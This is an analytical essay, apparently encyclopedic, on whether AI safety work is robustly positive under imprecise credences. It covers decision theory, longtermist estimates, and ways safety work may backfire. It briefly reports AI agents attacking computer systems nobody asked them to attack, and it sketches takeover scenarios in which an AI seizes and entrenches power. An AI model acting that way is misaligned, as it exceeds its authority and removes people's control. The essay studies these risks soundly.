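# Whether reducing AI catastrophe risk is robustly positive under imprecise credences

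## What would it mean for AI safety work to be robustly positive?

AI safety work is research, policy or advocacy that aims to make an AI catastrophe less likely. An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The work ranges from technical methods for controlling AI systems to campaigns for a pause in their development. Debate about it is usually over how much good it does, but there is also a smaller literature on whether anyone can say that it does good at all.

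One can doubt that AI safety work is robustly positive without thinking that AI is harmless. The doubt starts from an impartial standard, which counts everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. By that standard, the work's largest effects are probably in the far future, where evidence is thinnest, and the work could also backfire. The question is whether doing it is still better than not doing it for someone who admits how little they know about those effects. To answer that, we first have to define "better" for someone whose beliefs are that unsettled.

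### From one probability function to many

The usual measure of an option with uncertain results is its expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. If p(ω) is the probability of a state of the world ω, and A(ω) is the value of what option A brings about in that state, then

EV_p(A) = Σ p(ω) · A(ω)

Suppose a project has a 10% chance of producing a benefit worth 100 and a 90% chance of doing harm worth 5. Its expected value is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. Doing nothing is worth 0, so someone who maximises expected value would go ahead, even though the project will most likely do harm.

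The sum needs a probability for every state. Orthodox Bayesians supply these by requiring that a person's degrees of belief, or credences, form a single probability function p. Critics object that the evidence often gives no reason to settle on one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the probability that global temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If 0.75 seems right, it is hard to say why 0.75001 would be wrong.

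*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) describes an AI case with the same difficulty, in which someone wants to know whether campaigning for a pause in AI development would lower the risk of catastrophe. A pause could give safety research time to catch up and institutions time to prepare. It could also come too early, while AI models still differ too much from the dangerous ones for the research to apply to them, or it could restrain only the careful developers and let the reckless ones advance. After long thought, this person would say "lowers the risk" if forced to guess, but the guess feels arbitrary, and so would saying that the campaign is equally likely to lower or raise the risk.

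Imprecise credences are meant for people in this position. They replace the single p with a set of probability functions, containing every function that the person's evidence and judgement don't rule out. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen named this set the representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a committee whose members each hold one precise set of opinions. For a coin you know is fair, every function gives heads a probability of 0.5. For a coin of unknown bias, the probabilities they give may cover the whole interval from 0 to 1. A precise Bayesian would typically assign 0.5 in both cases, which doesn't distinguish between them.

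One objection to intervals is that they replace one arbitrary number with two. DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints are arbitrary and doubts that any formal model fits a vague state of mind perfectly, but argues that an interval commits a person to less than a single number does. A person can also think for as long as they like and still find no reason to prefer one probability function in the set to another, so the interval is not a margin of error around a true credence that more thinking would uncover.

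### Comparing options on every function

With many probability functions, each option has many expected values, and "choose the highest" is no longer an instruction anyone can follow. The rule that dominates this debate is maximality. Write R for the representor. Then:

A is better than B if and only if EV_p(A) > EV_p(B) for every p in R.

An option is permissible unless some available alternative is better than it in this sense. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, defends this criterion as too plausible to rule out, but admits that it has faults. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares it with five others.

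Applying the rule to AI safety work means comparing the work with a default, which is what the person would do otherwise, such as taking a different job, making a different donation or carrying on with life. Three verdicts then matter.

- The work is *robustly positive* if it has higher expected value than the default on every function in the representor.
- It is *robustly negative* if it has lower expected value than the default on every function.
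- The work and the default are *incomparable* if neither is better on every function and they are not equal on every function.

This standard is demanding, because the work fails it if even one function gives the default a higher expected value. But the work can meet it even when a person has no idea how good the future will be. Suppose the default's expected value ranges from 10 to 90 across the functions, and the work adds 1 on each of them. The two ranges, 10 to 90 and 11 to 91, overlap almost completely, yet the work is robustly positive because its expected value is higher than the default's on every function. The ignorance that matters is therefore about the difference the work makes, not about the future in general.

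### The case of Jane

In *Ask Me Anything!*, an online question-and-answer session, MacAskill (2019) gave the example of Jane, who is deciding whether to join the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Her credence that joining would speed up AI development, rather than slow it down, is the interval [0.4, 0.6]. She is confident that speeding it up is bad.

MacAskill, a philosopher who works on the long-term future, gave no numbers for the stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that speeding up AI is worth −100 units, slowing it down is worth 100, and the default is worth 0. If Jane speeds up AI with probability q and otherwise slows it down, the job's expected value is 100(1 − q) − 100q, or 100 − 200q.

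| Probability that the job speeds up AI | Value of the job against the default | The same with a sure bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +20 | +25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +5 |
| 0.6 | −20 | −15 |

The job beats the default at the low end of the interval but loses to it at the high end. The two are therefore incomparable, and Jane may take the job or turn it down. MacAskill got the same result from a slightly different rule, on which an option is permissible if it does best on at least one function in the set. Mogensen points out that the two rules can differ in what they permit only when there are more than two options. MacAskill worried that the result applies widely, making almost every serious option permissible for someone with imprecise credences who cares mainly about the long term.

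In the same exchange, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that Jane's interval is suspiciously convenient, since it sits exactly around 0.5. That is true, but the symmetry matters little. With equal stakes, an interval of [0.45, 0.7] or [0.3, 0.55] also leaves the sign undetermined, because each includes values on both sides of 0.5. The assumption of equal stakes matters more. If slowing down would gain G and speeding up would lose L, the job has positive expected value exactly when q is below G/(G + L). Since Jane's interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the job is robustly positive if G is more than one and a half times L, and robustly negative if G is less than two-thirds of L. Imprecision produces incomparability only when the interval includes values on both sides of the break-even point, so someone who knows enough about the stakes can determine the sign without knowing any more about the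 probabilities.

Shulman also rejected imprecise credences altogether. He cited data from international politics to argue that forecasters who give exact numbers do better than those who round them off, so using an interval throws information away. DiGiovanni answers arguments of this kind by pointing out that nobody has a forecasting record on the far future, and that skill at geopolitical questions may not carry over. This is a good answer for questions about what a civilisation will be like in a million years, but it is weaker for Jane's question of whether one more hire speeds up a laboratory, which looks much more like the questions forecasters have practised on.

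### Why incomparable options are not tied

A small consideration can't settle Jane's choice as it would settle a tie, as the third column of the table shows. Suppose the job comes with a sure bonus worth 5, such as a donation her employer makes to a good cause whatever else happens. If Jane had a precise credence of 0.5, the job and the default would be equal without the bonus, so the bonus would decide. With her imprecise credences, the job is still worth −15 at the least favourable end of her interval. The bonus would have to exceed 20 for the job to be better than the default on every credence function.

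When two options are incomparable, a small enough improvement to one does not make it better than the other. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening, and it is the standard test for telling incomparability from indifference. Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good bales of hay, faces a tie, so an extra handful on either side should get it moving. *Share the Sugar* (2024) treats insensitivity to small enough improvements as part of what incomparability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same feature to answer the objection that the distinction makes no difference to behaviour.

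Evidence can act as a sweetener too. DiGiovanni imagines someone who gives some weight to the roughly 34,000 people who signed an open letter calling for an AI pause, but who still finds the sign of a pause indeterminate. If the list then grows to 40,000, every function in the person's representor should shift slightly in favour of the pause, but they need not all end up favouring it. This limits a common defence of AI safety work, that the big imponderables cancel out and so small, definite benefits, such as a few more trained researchers, should decide. Small benefits can break a tie, but they do not decide between options that the imponderables leave incomparable.

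### Where the wide intervals come from

Nobody can foresee most consequences of their actions, but this is usually harmless. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. The delay might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But walking on could just as plausibly do the same, so the two possibilities cancel in expectation.

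Greaves contrasts this with what she calls complex cluelessness, which arises between two options when three conditions hold:

1. There are reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first option would tend, systematically, to be substantially better than those of the second.
2. There are reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

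The AI pause meets all three. The hope that safety research catches up and the fear that reckless developers gain ground are not symmetric, so they don't cancel by symmetry. Greaves tentatively suggests modelling such cases with imprecise credences, but allows that the precise Bayesian may be right. She also notes that everyday choices, such as which degree to take or whether to have children, have the same structure, and that few people feel paralysed by them. Her conditions describe the kind of reasons a person has, but not how wide the person's credence intervals should be, and that width determines whether two options are incomparable.

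Mogensen applied maximality to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for critically ill children. Bed nets save lives, but they also affect population size, economic growth and perhaps, very slightly, the chance of human extinction. On some reasonable probability functions, those effects make the nets the worse choice. An impartial donor with imprecise credences is therefore not required to prefer them.

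Mogensen doubts that work aimed directly at the long-term future would do better. There is little evidence that efforts to reduce extinction risk succeed, and no more is forthcoming, so he is sceptical in advance that such efforts will turn out to be obligatory. He grants that he cannot prove that a rational person's credences must spread so widely, and that his argument relies on intuition. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, tries to justify this spread by appealing to unawareness, the fact that people have not conceived of many of the outcomes that matter.

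### Two ways for the work to fail

Whether AI safety work is robustly positive depends on whether it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe and whether lowering that risk is good. DiGiovanni gives each condition a name, crediting the framework to Anni Leskelä.

*Implementation robustness* is the condition that the work moves its target as intended and has no side effects that outweigh the gain. The work could fail this condition if, as Jane worries, a safety researcher helps the laboratory move faster. It could also fail if better safety methods make AI companies complacent, or if the work intensifies a rivalry between great powers that ends in war with new weapons.

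*Outcome robustness* is the condition that moving the targeted outcome in the intended direction would be good overall. It can fail even if the work has its intended effect. After an AI catastrophe, AI systems might go on to settle space, as humans might if they kept control. Someone who cares impartially about everything that happens afterwards has to compare these two futures, each of which could be very good or very bad.

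A simple formula shows how the conditions fit together. Let d be the amount by which the work lowers the probability of catastrophe. Let g be how much better the futures it rescues are than the catastrophes it averts, and let s be the value of all its side effects. The work then changes expected value by

d · g + s

and it is robustly positive if this total is above zero on every function in the representor. Outcome robustness requires g to be positive throughout. Implementation robustness requires d to be positive throughout and s never to be bad enough to cancel the gain. If both conditions hold, the total is positive on every function.

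Meeting one of these conditions is not enough. Suppose the work lowers the risk by one percentage point on every function and has no side effects, but g runs from −20 to 100. The total then runs from −0.2 to 1, so the sign is open even though the work reduces the risk. DiGiovanni warns that people often check one condition, find that it holds and declare the whole intervention robust. Worrying side effects also don't by themselves show that a project's sign is open, because side effects may be good, or the main benefit may be large enough to outweigh bad ones.

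### Why "positive" does not mean "choose it"

Calling a piece of AI safety work robustly positive compares it only with the default, so even a proof that it is robustly positive wouldn't show how it compares with other options. DiGiovanni describes a case with three options, illustrated here with invented numbers and a representor that contains just two functions.

| Option | Value on function 1 | Value on function 2 |
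|---|---|---|
| Default | 0 | 0 |
| Small, safe project | 1 | 1 |
| Campaign for a pause | 10 | −10 |

The safe project beats the default on both functions, so it is robustly positive. The campaign does not, and it is incomparable with the default. The campaign is also incomparable with the safe project, because it does better on function 1 and worse on function 2. Under maximality, the person should not stick with the default, because the safe project is better, but they have no consequentialist reason to choose the safe project over the campaign.

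If we add a second safe project worth 2 on both functions, the first is still robustly positive but becomes impermissible. A search for robustly positive interventions, which discussions of this topic often describe as the goal, can therefore end with an impermissible option.

A project's influence on other people can also change whether it is robustly positive. Suppose that Bob will run the pause campaign unless the first safe project distracts him, in which case he will do nothing. On function 1, the project adds 1 but loses the 10 that Bob's campaign would have been worth, for a net of −9. On function 2, it adds 1 and prevents a loss of 10, for a net of +11. The project is robustly positive on its own but not once its effect on Bob is counted, even though the campaign it displaces is not robustly positive either. Such situations are ordinary in a field whose members recruit from one another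 and compete for the same funders.

AI safety work that fails the test is still permissible if it is incomparable with the default and no other available option beats it on every function. A person may then choose on grounds other than total consequences. DiGiovanni mentions moral constraints on what one may do to others and duties to address ongoing atrocities such as factory farming, but asks what could justify projects aimed at the far future apart from beliefs about their long-term effects. One possible answer for AI safety work is that an AI catastrophe could also kill people who are alive today. That answer succeeds only if people may set aside the long-run effects whose balance they cannot judge, a proposal known as bracketing.

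## Why do some hold that reducing AI risk is clearly positive?

The case that AI safety work is robustly positive depends mainly on timing. Nobody can trace the effects of most acts for more than a few decades. But an AI catastrophe could happen soon, and its effects would last. To influence the far future by preventing one, a person needs to foresee events only up to the catastrophe, not through the millions of years after it.

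In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) develop and quantify this argument. They defend the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's biggest decisions. The paper first appeared in 2019, and a version of it is now a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

### Outcomes that last

One reason to doubt that anybody can improve the far future is that the difference an act makes may fade with time, until its expected long-run effect is negligible. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this happens with many decisions. They look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, which are conditions that the world would probably stay in for an extremely long time once it got there. An act can have lasting expected effects if three things are true:

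1. At least two persistent states are possible, and they differ greatly in value.
2. The world is not yet in either of them but could settle into one in the foreseeable future.
3. Something people can do now changes the probability that it settles into the better one.

Few acts meet all three conditions. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney therefore distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive kind.

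Human extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill's best-documented example of work to prevent it is NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which looks for asteroids on course for Earth. By 2012 the survey had cost $71 million and tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Looking for an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit, so there is little doubt that the survey reduces the risk.

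Control of the world by a superintelligent AI system could be just as lasting. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that such a system might seize power because power helps it achieve its goals, or that a dictator might use it to dominate the world and then hand control to an AI successor with the dictator's values. In either case the ruling system could copy itself, would not age and could watch for any sign of rebellion, so its rule might last as long as civilisation does. This would be a lock-in, an event that makes the broad course of the future very hard to change.

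Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI work has an advantage over other work against extinction, because it could do good even if extinction would not be bad. On some views in population ethics, extinction is not bad in itself, since it leaves no future person worse off. Other people expect the future to contain more bad than good, and so see little reason to prolong it. But an AI system that took control might settle the stars and create vast numbers of beings, so the future population would be large either way. Safety work would then improve the lives in that future, whether or not they would otherwise have been good.

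This reply gives some support to outcome robustness, because it removes the need to show that a populated future is better than an empty one. But it applies only to takeovers that leave a large population, and it assumes that human control would lead to a better future than AI control, which is a separate dispute. It also assumes implementation robustness. If a safety project made a takeover more likely, lock-in would make the harm last as long as the benefit would have.

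### The estimate for AI safety work

In the 2021 working paper, Greaves and MacAskill estimate what $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on AI safety would achieve. They put the probability of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century at 0.1% or more. They suppose that the money would avert the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives an absolute risk reduction of 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Since $1 billion is ten million times $100, each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion.

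The value of reducing AI catastrophe risk depends on how many lives the future would hold if the catastrophe didn't happen. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of that number, the lowest of which leaves out space settlement and conscious AI.

| Estimate | Expected number of future lives | Equivalent lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 1 million |
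| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | 100 |

For comparison, they assume bed nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Even on the restricted estimate, AI safety work does 4,000 times as much good per dollar.

The inputs are judgements, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their 0.1% is well below the estimates in the surveys they cite, including a 2018 survey in which the median answer of 352 AI researchers was 5%. The 1% is their own figure. They call the neglect of the field crucial to their argument and cite figures from 2020, when the only major foundation focused on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it. If the field has grown, the next $100 probably buys less than it did then.

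The arguments that AI is dangerous may also be weaker than the surveys suggest. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) states that doubts about those arguments could weaken the case for longtermism and make other causes more attractive. But a smaller risk or a larger field would only reduce the benefit of work on AI risk, not make that work harmful. On the restricted estimate, the benefit could shrink by a factor of 4,000 before it fell to that of bed nets.

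The sign of the effect is much less secure than its size, because the calculation counts the catastrophes that the money averts but not any it causes. With a 0.1% risk and a 1% success rate, $1 billion averts a catastrophe in one out of every 100,000 possible futures. If it causes a catastrophe in more than one out of 100,000, it raises the risk overall. With a 5% risk and the same success rate, it would have to cause a catastrophe in one out of 2,000 to cancel the gain. Assuming a low initial risk is therefore a cautious way to estimate how much good the work does, but not to judge whether it does good, because a smaller chance of backfiring would be enough to cancel the gain.

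### What the representor claim requires

Greaves and MacAskill know that critics will call their numbers arbitrary, so they work out how pessimistic someone would have to be for bed nets to save more lives per dollar. Suppose the future holds only 10¹⁴ expected lives, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. Each $100 would then save 0.001 lives, fewer than the same money spent on bed nets. They regard this combination of beliefs as unreasonable, though they admit this is contentious.

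They extend the claim to imprecise credences, without deciding whether rational people should have them. In their view, no reasonable representor contains a probability function on which AI risk work saves only 0.001 lives per $100. They add that this is less clear than the claim about a single precise credence. If they are right, then on every function in a reasonable representor, the work is better than wasting the money and better than the near-term benefits of bed nets.

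Reaching that conclusion requires ruling out every credence function on which the work does harm, not just one very small benefit. The pessimistic example doesn't test this, because it multiplies three positive numbers, which always gives a positive result. Someone who thinks the work may backfire is objecting instead that the reduction in risk may be negative.

In any case, it would be odd to exclude functions on which $100 saves 0.001 lives while keeping functions on which it does harm. Suppose that $100 saves 100 lives on one function in the representor and causes 100 deaths on another. Many models of imprecise credence require the representor to contain every weighted mixture of its members. If it does, then $100 saves exactly 0.001 lives on a mixture that gives slightly more than half the weight to the favourable function. So anyone who accepts mixtures, and who thinks $100 does a lot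 of good on some function in the representor, can defend Greaves and MacAskill's claim only by ruling out every harmful function.

Greaves and MacAskill address harm in an earlier passage on everyday cluelessness, where they write that it would be too pessimistic to insist that "success is no more likely than counterproductivity". This is their most direct support for implementation robustness, and it is reasonable, though limited. People who try to make something safer and plan carefully usually have better than even odds of success. But someone with imprecise credences can resist this argument without insisting that backfiring is at least as likely as success. They only have to be unable to rule it out. As in Jane's case, the sign of the expected value also depends on the relative stakes of success and backfiring.

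A defender can answer that evidence should rule some credence functions out. No reasonable representor contains a function on which bed nets cause malaria, and someone who has studied a particular safety project closely may likewise be able to exclude functions on which it backfires. The estimate is also for "carefully targeted" spending, so it need not cover every campaign or research programme described as AI safety. This is a fair answer, but it has to be made project by project, with evidence about how each could go wrong. Outcome robustness and the possibilities that nobody has thought of must still be addressed separately, though Greaves and MacAskill believe their numbers already allow for the latter.

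### Tarsney's model of persistence

The lock-in argument also depends on how long a lock-in would last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) models how much this matters by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. One is a public health programme that yields 10,000 years of healthy life, and he sets its value at 1. The other, called L, tries to put the world in a target state at the start of the far future, 1,000 years from now. In his working example, L reduces existential risk, and the target state is that an intelligent civilisation exists somewhere in the part of the universe reachable from Earth.

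Tarsney's central idea is the nullifying event, which cancels the difference that L made. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that L saved, or a new civilisation could arise where the old one had died out. After either event, it no longer matters whether L succeeded. If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, the probability that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt), which works like a discount rate on the future. The value of L is then

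EV(L) = p × ∫ [v_e + v_s · n((t − t_l)s)] · e^(−rt) dt

with t running from 0, the start of the far future, to t_f. Here v_e is the yearly value at stake on Earth, t_l is the time at which humans begin settling other stars, and n gives the number of stars within a certain distance of Earth. The other main parameters are these:

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Change in the probability of the target state | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
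| v_s | Yearly value at stake per settled star | 30,000, or 10²⁰ if settlers use each star's energy to run simulated minds |
| s | Speed of settlement | One tenth of the speed of light |
| t_f | When the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ years |
| r | Nullifying events per year | Varied |

Tarsney deliberately makes p small. He assumes that humanity could change its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for 1,000 years. He then gives L a share of that point equal to the share of humanity's working hours that $1 million would buy.

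With the lower value for v_s, L beats the health programme as long as r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney considers this threshold towards the high end of plausible rates, so the model favours L, but not conclusively. The most pessimistic published estimate of near-term risk that he found, by the astronomer Martin Rees, is equivalent to about 0.0069 a year. L would lose if the rate stayed that high into the far future. Tarsney's overall verdict is mixed because, on some plausible views, L wins only because of tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

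The threshold hardly depends on p. The volume of settled space grows with the cube of time, so near the threshold the value of L is roughly proportional to p/r⁴. If p were 10,000 times smaller, the threshold would fall only tenfold. The model is therefore a good answer to people who think that L's effect on the risk is positive but tiny.

Tarsney's argument doesn't rebut the view that the effect may be negative. He notes that p, as a difference between two probabilities, can be below zero, but adds that nobody would consider L as a way of reaching the target state unless they judged p to be positive. He also assumes precise probabilities and sets harmful side effects aside. Suppose instead that p runs from −2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ across a representor. At the threshold rate, the value of L then runs from −1 to 1. If r is half as large, it runs from −16 to 16. Greater persistence widens the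 interval in both directions, so it still includes zero.

Tarsney's model supports the claim that a successful project would have large and lasting effects, but it assumes both implementation robustness, by taking p to be positive, and outcome robustness, by taking the target state to be the better one. The second assumption is strong in the case of AI. If AI systems took control and settled space, there would still be an intelligent civilisation, so Tarsney's target state would still hold. Applying the model to a takeover requires redefining the target state as human control. Then v_e and v_s measure how much better human control would be than AI control, and they are negative if it would be worse.

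### Precaution under uncertainty

Some argue that even people who find all such estimates too speculative, and so are agnostic about how dangerous AI is, should support AI safety work. A person who doesn't know which way of estimating the risk is right should spread their credence over several. Some methods give a very low risk, for instance because humanity has never wiped itself out. Others give a high one, because many experts are worried or because earlier human species did badly when more intelligent competitors appeared. An average over such different methods is unlikely to be close to zero, and even a 0.1% risk would justify some spending. People who live near a nuclear power plant want it to have safety engineers, even though its chance of catastrophic failure may be less than one in a thousand.

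The argument calls for some precaution, not for most of the world's resources, and it is hard to refute by attacking any single estimate of the risk. But it shows only that there is a danger worth reducing, and it assumes both robustness conditions. Engineers at a power plant use procedures tested over decades, and nobody thinks a meltdown might be good overall. AI safety work has neither advantage to the same degree. Modesty about models also applies to safety work. Someone who can't rule out the models on which AI is dangerous may be equally unable to rule out those on which safety work backfires, and with imprecise credences there is no single average across the models to settle the matter.

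Some people in AI safety reply that this asks too much of them. They are trying to make one specific bad outcome less likely, which they see as an ordinary practical aim, like preventing deaths from a disease. They don't claim to know the sum of all effects until the end of time. The comparison gives some support to implementation robustness, because the causes of a catastrophe in the coming decades are much easier to study than the fate of a civilisation in a million years. It is weaker on feedback, because a malaria programme can count deaths, whereas safety researchers can measure only intermediate results, such as how often a monitoring system catches a misbehaving AI model, and must infer from these how the probability of catastrophe changes.

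Defenders of this reply treat whether lowering that probability is good as a separate question. They usually answer that it is, because extinction is final, while survivors can still correct their mistakes. This appeal to option value applies better to extinction than to a takeover, which might leave non-human agents able to correct mistakes.

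## Could AI safety work raise the risk it aims to lower?

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate leaves out any catastrophes that safety work might cause. Methods that make AI models safer can also make them more useful, which attracts investment and speeds up development. People who fear AI may found or staff the companies that advance it fastest. Visible safeguards may make those companies complacent, and a new project may draw people away from a better one. Each of these effects threatens implementation robustness, regardless of what happens in the far future. There is some evidence about them, but nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the safety work.

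Faster AI development leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to build artificial general intelligence, points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the AI systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Fierce competition also gives companies a reason to put staff and AI labour into capabilities instead of safety.

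### Training from human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, the developer trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and the original model learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form of the method in 2017 as safety research, because they wanted AI systems to learn goals that nobody can write down precisely.

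The method was also commercially valuable. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. Later that year the company used the method to make ChatGPT.

Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on it from 2017 to 2020 and rejects the arguments that it did more harm than good. He thinks such research is good only if it addresses real problems of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.

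One commenter on Christiano's post guessed that if ChatGPT added $10 billion to a total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, a rise of 2% to 5%, it might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks. The commenter acknowledged that ChatGPT had also sped things up in other ways. The other side thought that ChatGPT and similar products had to account for some $50 billion to $125 billion of investment. Scaling the first estimate in proportion gives roughly one to six months, though RLHF would be only partly responsible.

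A common reply is that someone else would have done the same work. According to another comment on the post, the team behind ChatGPT already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have turned to language models after GPT-3's success even without RLHF. If nobody had adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

This is plausible, but if others would soon have invented RLHF anyway, the original work deserves less credit for its safety benefits as well as less blame for its commercial effects. The reply therefore defends the work only if its commercial benefits were easier to replace than its safety benefits. That could be true, since companies have a stronger incentive to find what makes a product sell than to find out whether a model is trustworthy. But the history of RLHF can't confirm it, because the same technique provided both.

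Better control over a model's behaviour helps whoever controls it, including people who want to misuse it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, but that they may still be worth using if they reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than they raise the risk of misuse.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

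If safety research often improves capabilities by accident, models that score higher on capability tests should often score higher on safety tests too. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this with benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. They took chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and extracted a single component that explained about 71% of the variation, which they used as a measure of general capability. They then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with this measure, after adjusting the safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

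| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
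| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the four benchmarks at the top of the table are hard to distinguish from capability tests, and a project to raise those scores may speed up AI without adding much safety. More capable models did worse on the two benchmarks at the bottom. General progress wasn't going to fix those problems, so research on them was less likely to be capability research in practice.

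The correlations don't show that any safety project did harm, because they are calculated across finished models and can't show whether a particular piece of research made the next model arrive sooner. A high correlation might even mean that general progress improves that aspect of safety without dedicated work, in which case safety work on it would be redundant but not dangerous. The models are also old by now. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability, which may be the most useful finding for judging a new project, so a researcher's argument that a project is "pure safety" is weak evidence until somebody measures it.

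### Complacency

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. This may mislead the company as well as the public. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance that each use of a model in a dangerous setting ends in disaster, and the reassured company then allows three times as many such uses. The total risk rises by about half, even though the safeguard works as intended.

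There is some evidence that companies offer reassurances they have not adequately supported. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the discussion of AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In particular, METR thought that a survey about the use of models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

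A milder verdict came by November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

These reviews are themselves safety work, and they show that such work can correct false reassurance as well as create it. But a weak report leads to complacency only if the company then takes risks it would otherwise have avoided, and neither review establishes that. Better evidence would come from comparing what companies release, and how soon, before and after they adopt a new safeguard.

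### Companies founded for the sake of safety

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders said they wanted AI to benefit humanity, and warned of the damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it badly. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also with safety as a stated aim. Both now compete to develop the most advanced AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, explains the reasoning behind the company. It would develop safety methods that others could adopt and attract talented people through its responsible practices, and so push competitors to match it. He believes this "race to the top" can make the overall risk lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

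In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei warns about, and that AI companies shouldn't be responsible for policing themselves. Commercial success also speeds up AI development. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, OpenAI's revenue has grown three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and more revenue means more money for computing power. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

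Amodei offers some evidence that Anthropic has changed how other companies behave. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is first-hand testimony, but Amodei has a large stake in the answer, and a rival's interest in a practice does not show that the risk of catastrophe has fallen.

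A better example is outside inspection. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. By November, the company had begun working with them, and a White House accord had advocated similar steps across the industry. Anthropic may have helped bring that about, but so may the alarm over an incident that summer, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The order of events doesn't show how much each contributed.

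### What the pace of progress at Anthropic shows

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public evidence on how fast a safety-minded company is moving. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

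A company working at twice its old rate makes two years' progress in one, which puts it 12 months ahead of its earlier trend. At 1.4 times the old rate, it is about five months ahead after a year. Neither figure measures the effect of founding Anthropic, because both compare progress with the past and not with a world without the company. If AI assistance is the main cause of the speedup, rivals with similar models would probably have sped up anyway. Anthropic's effect could also be larger than its own results show, if competing with it led those rivals to move faster.

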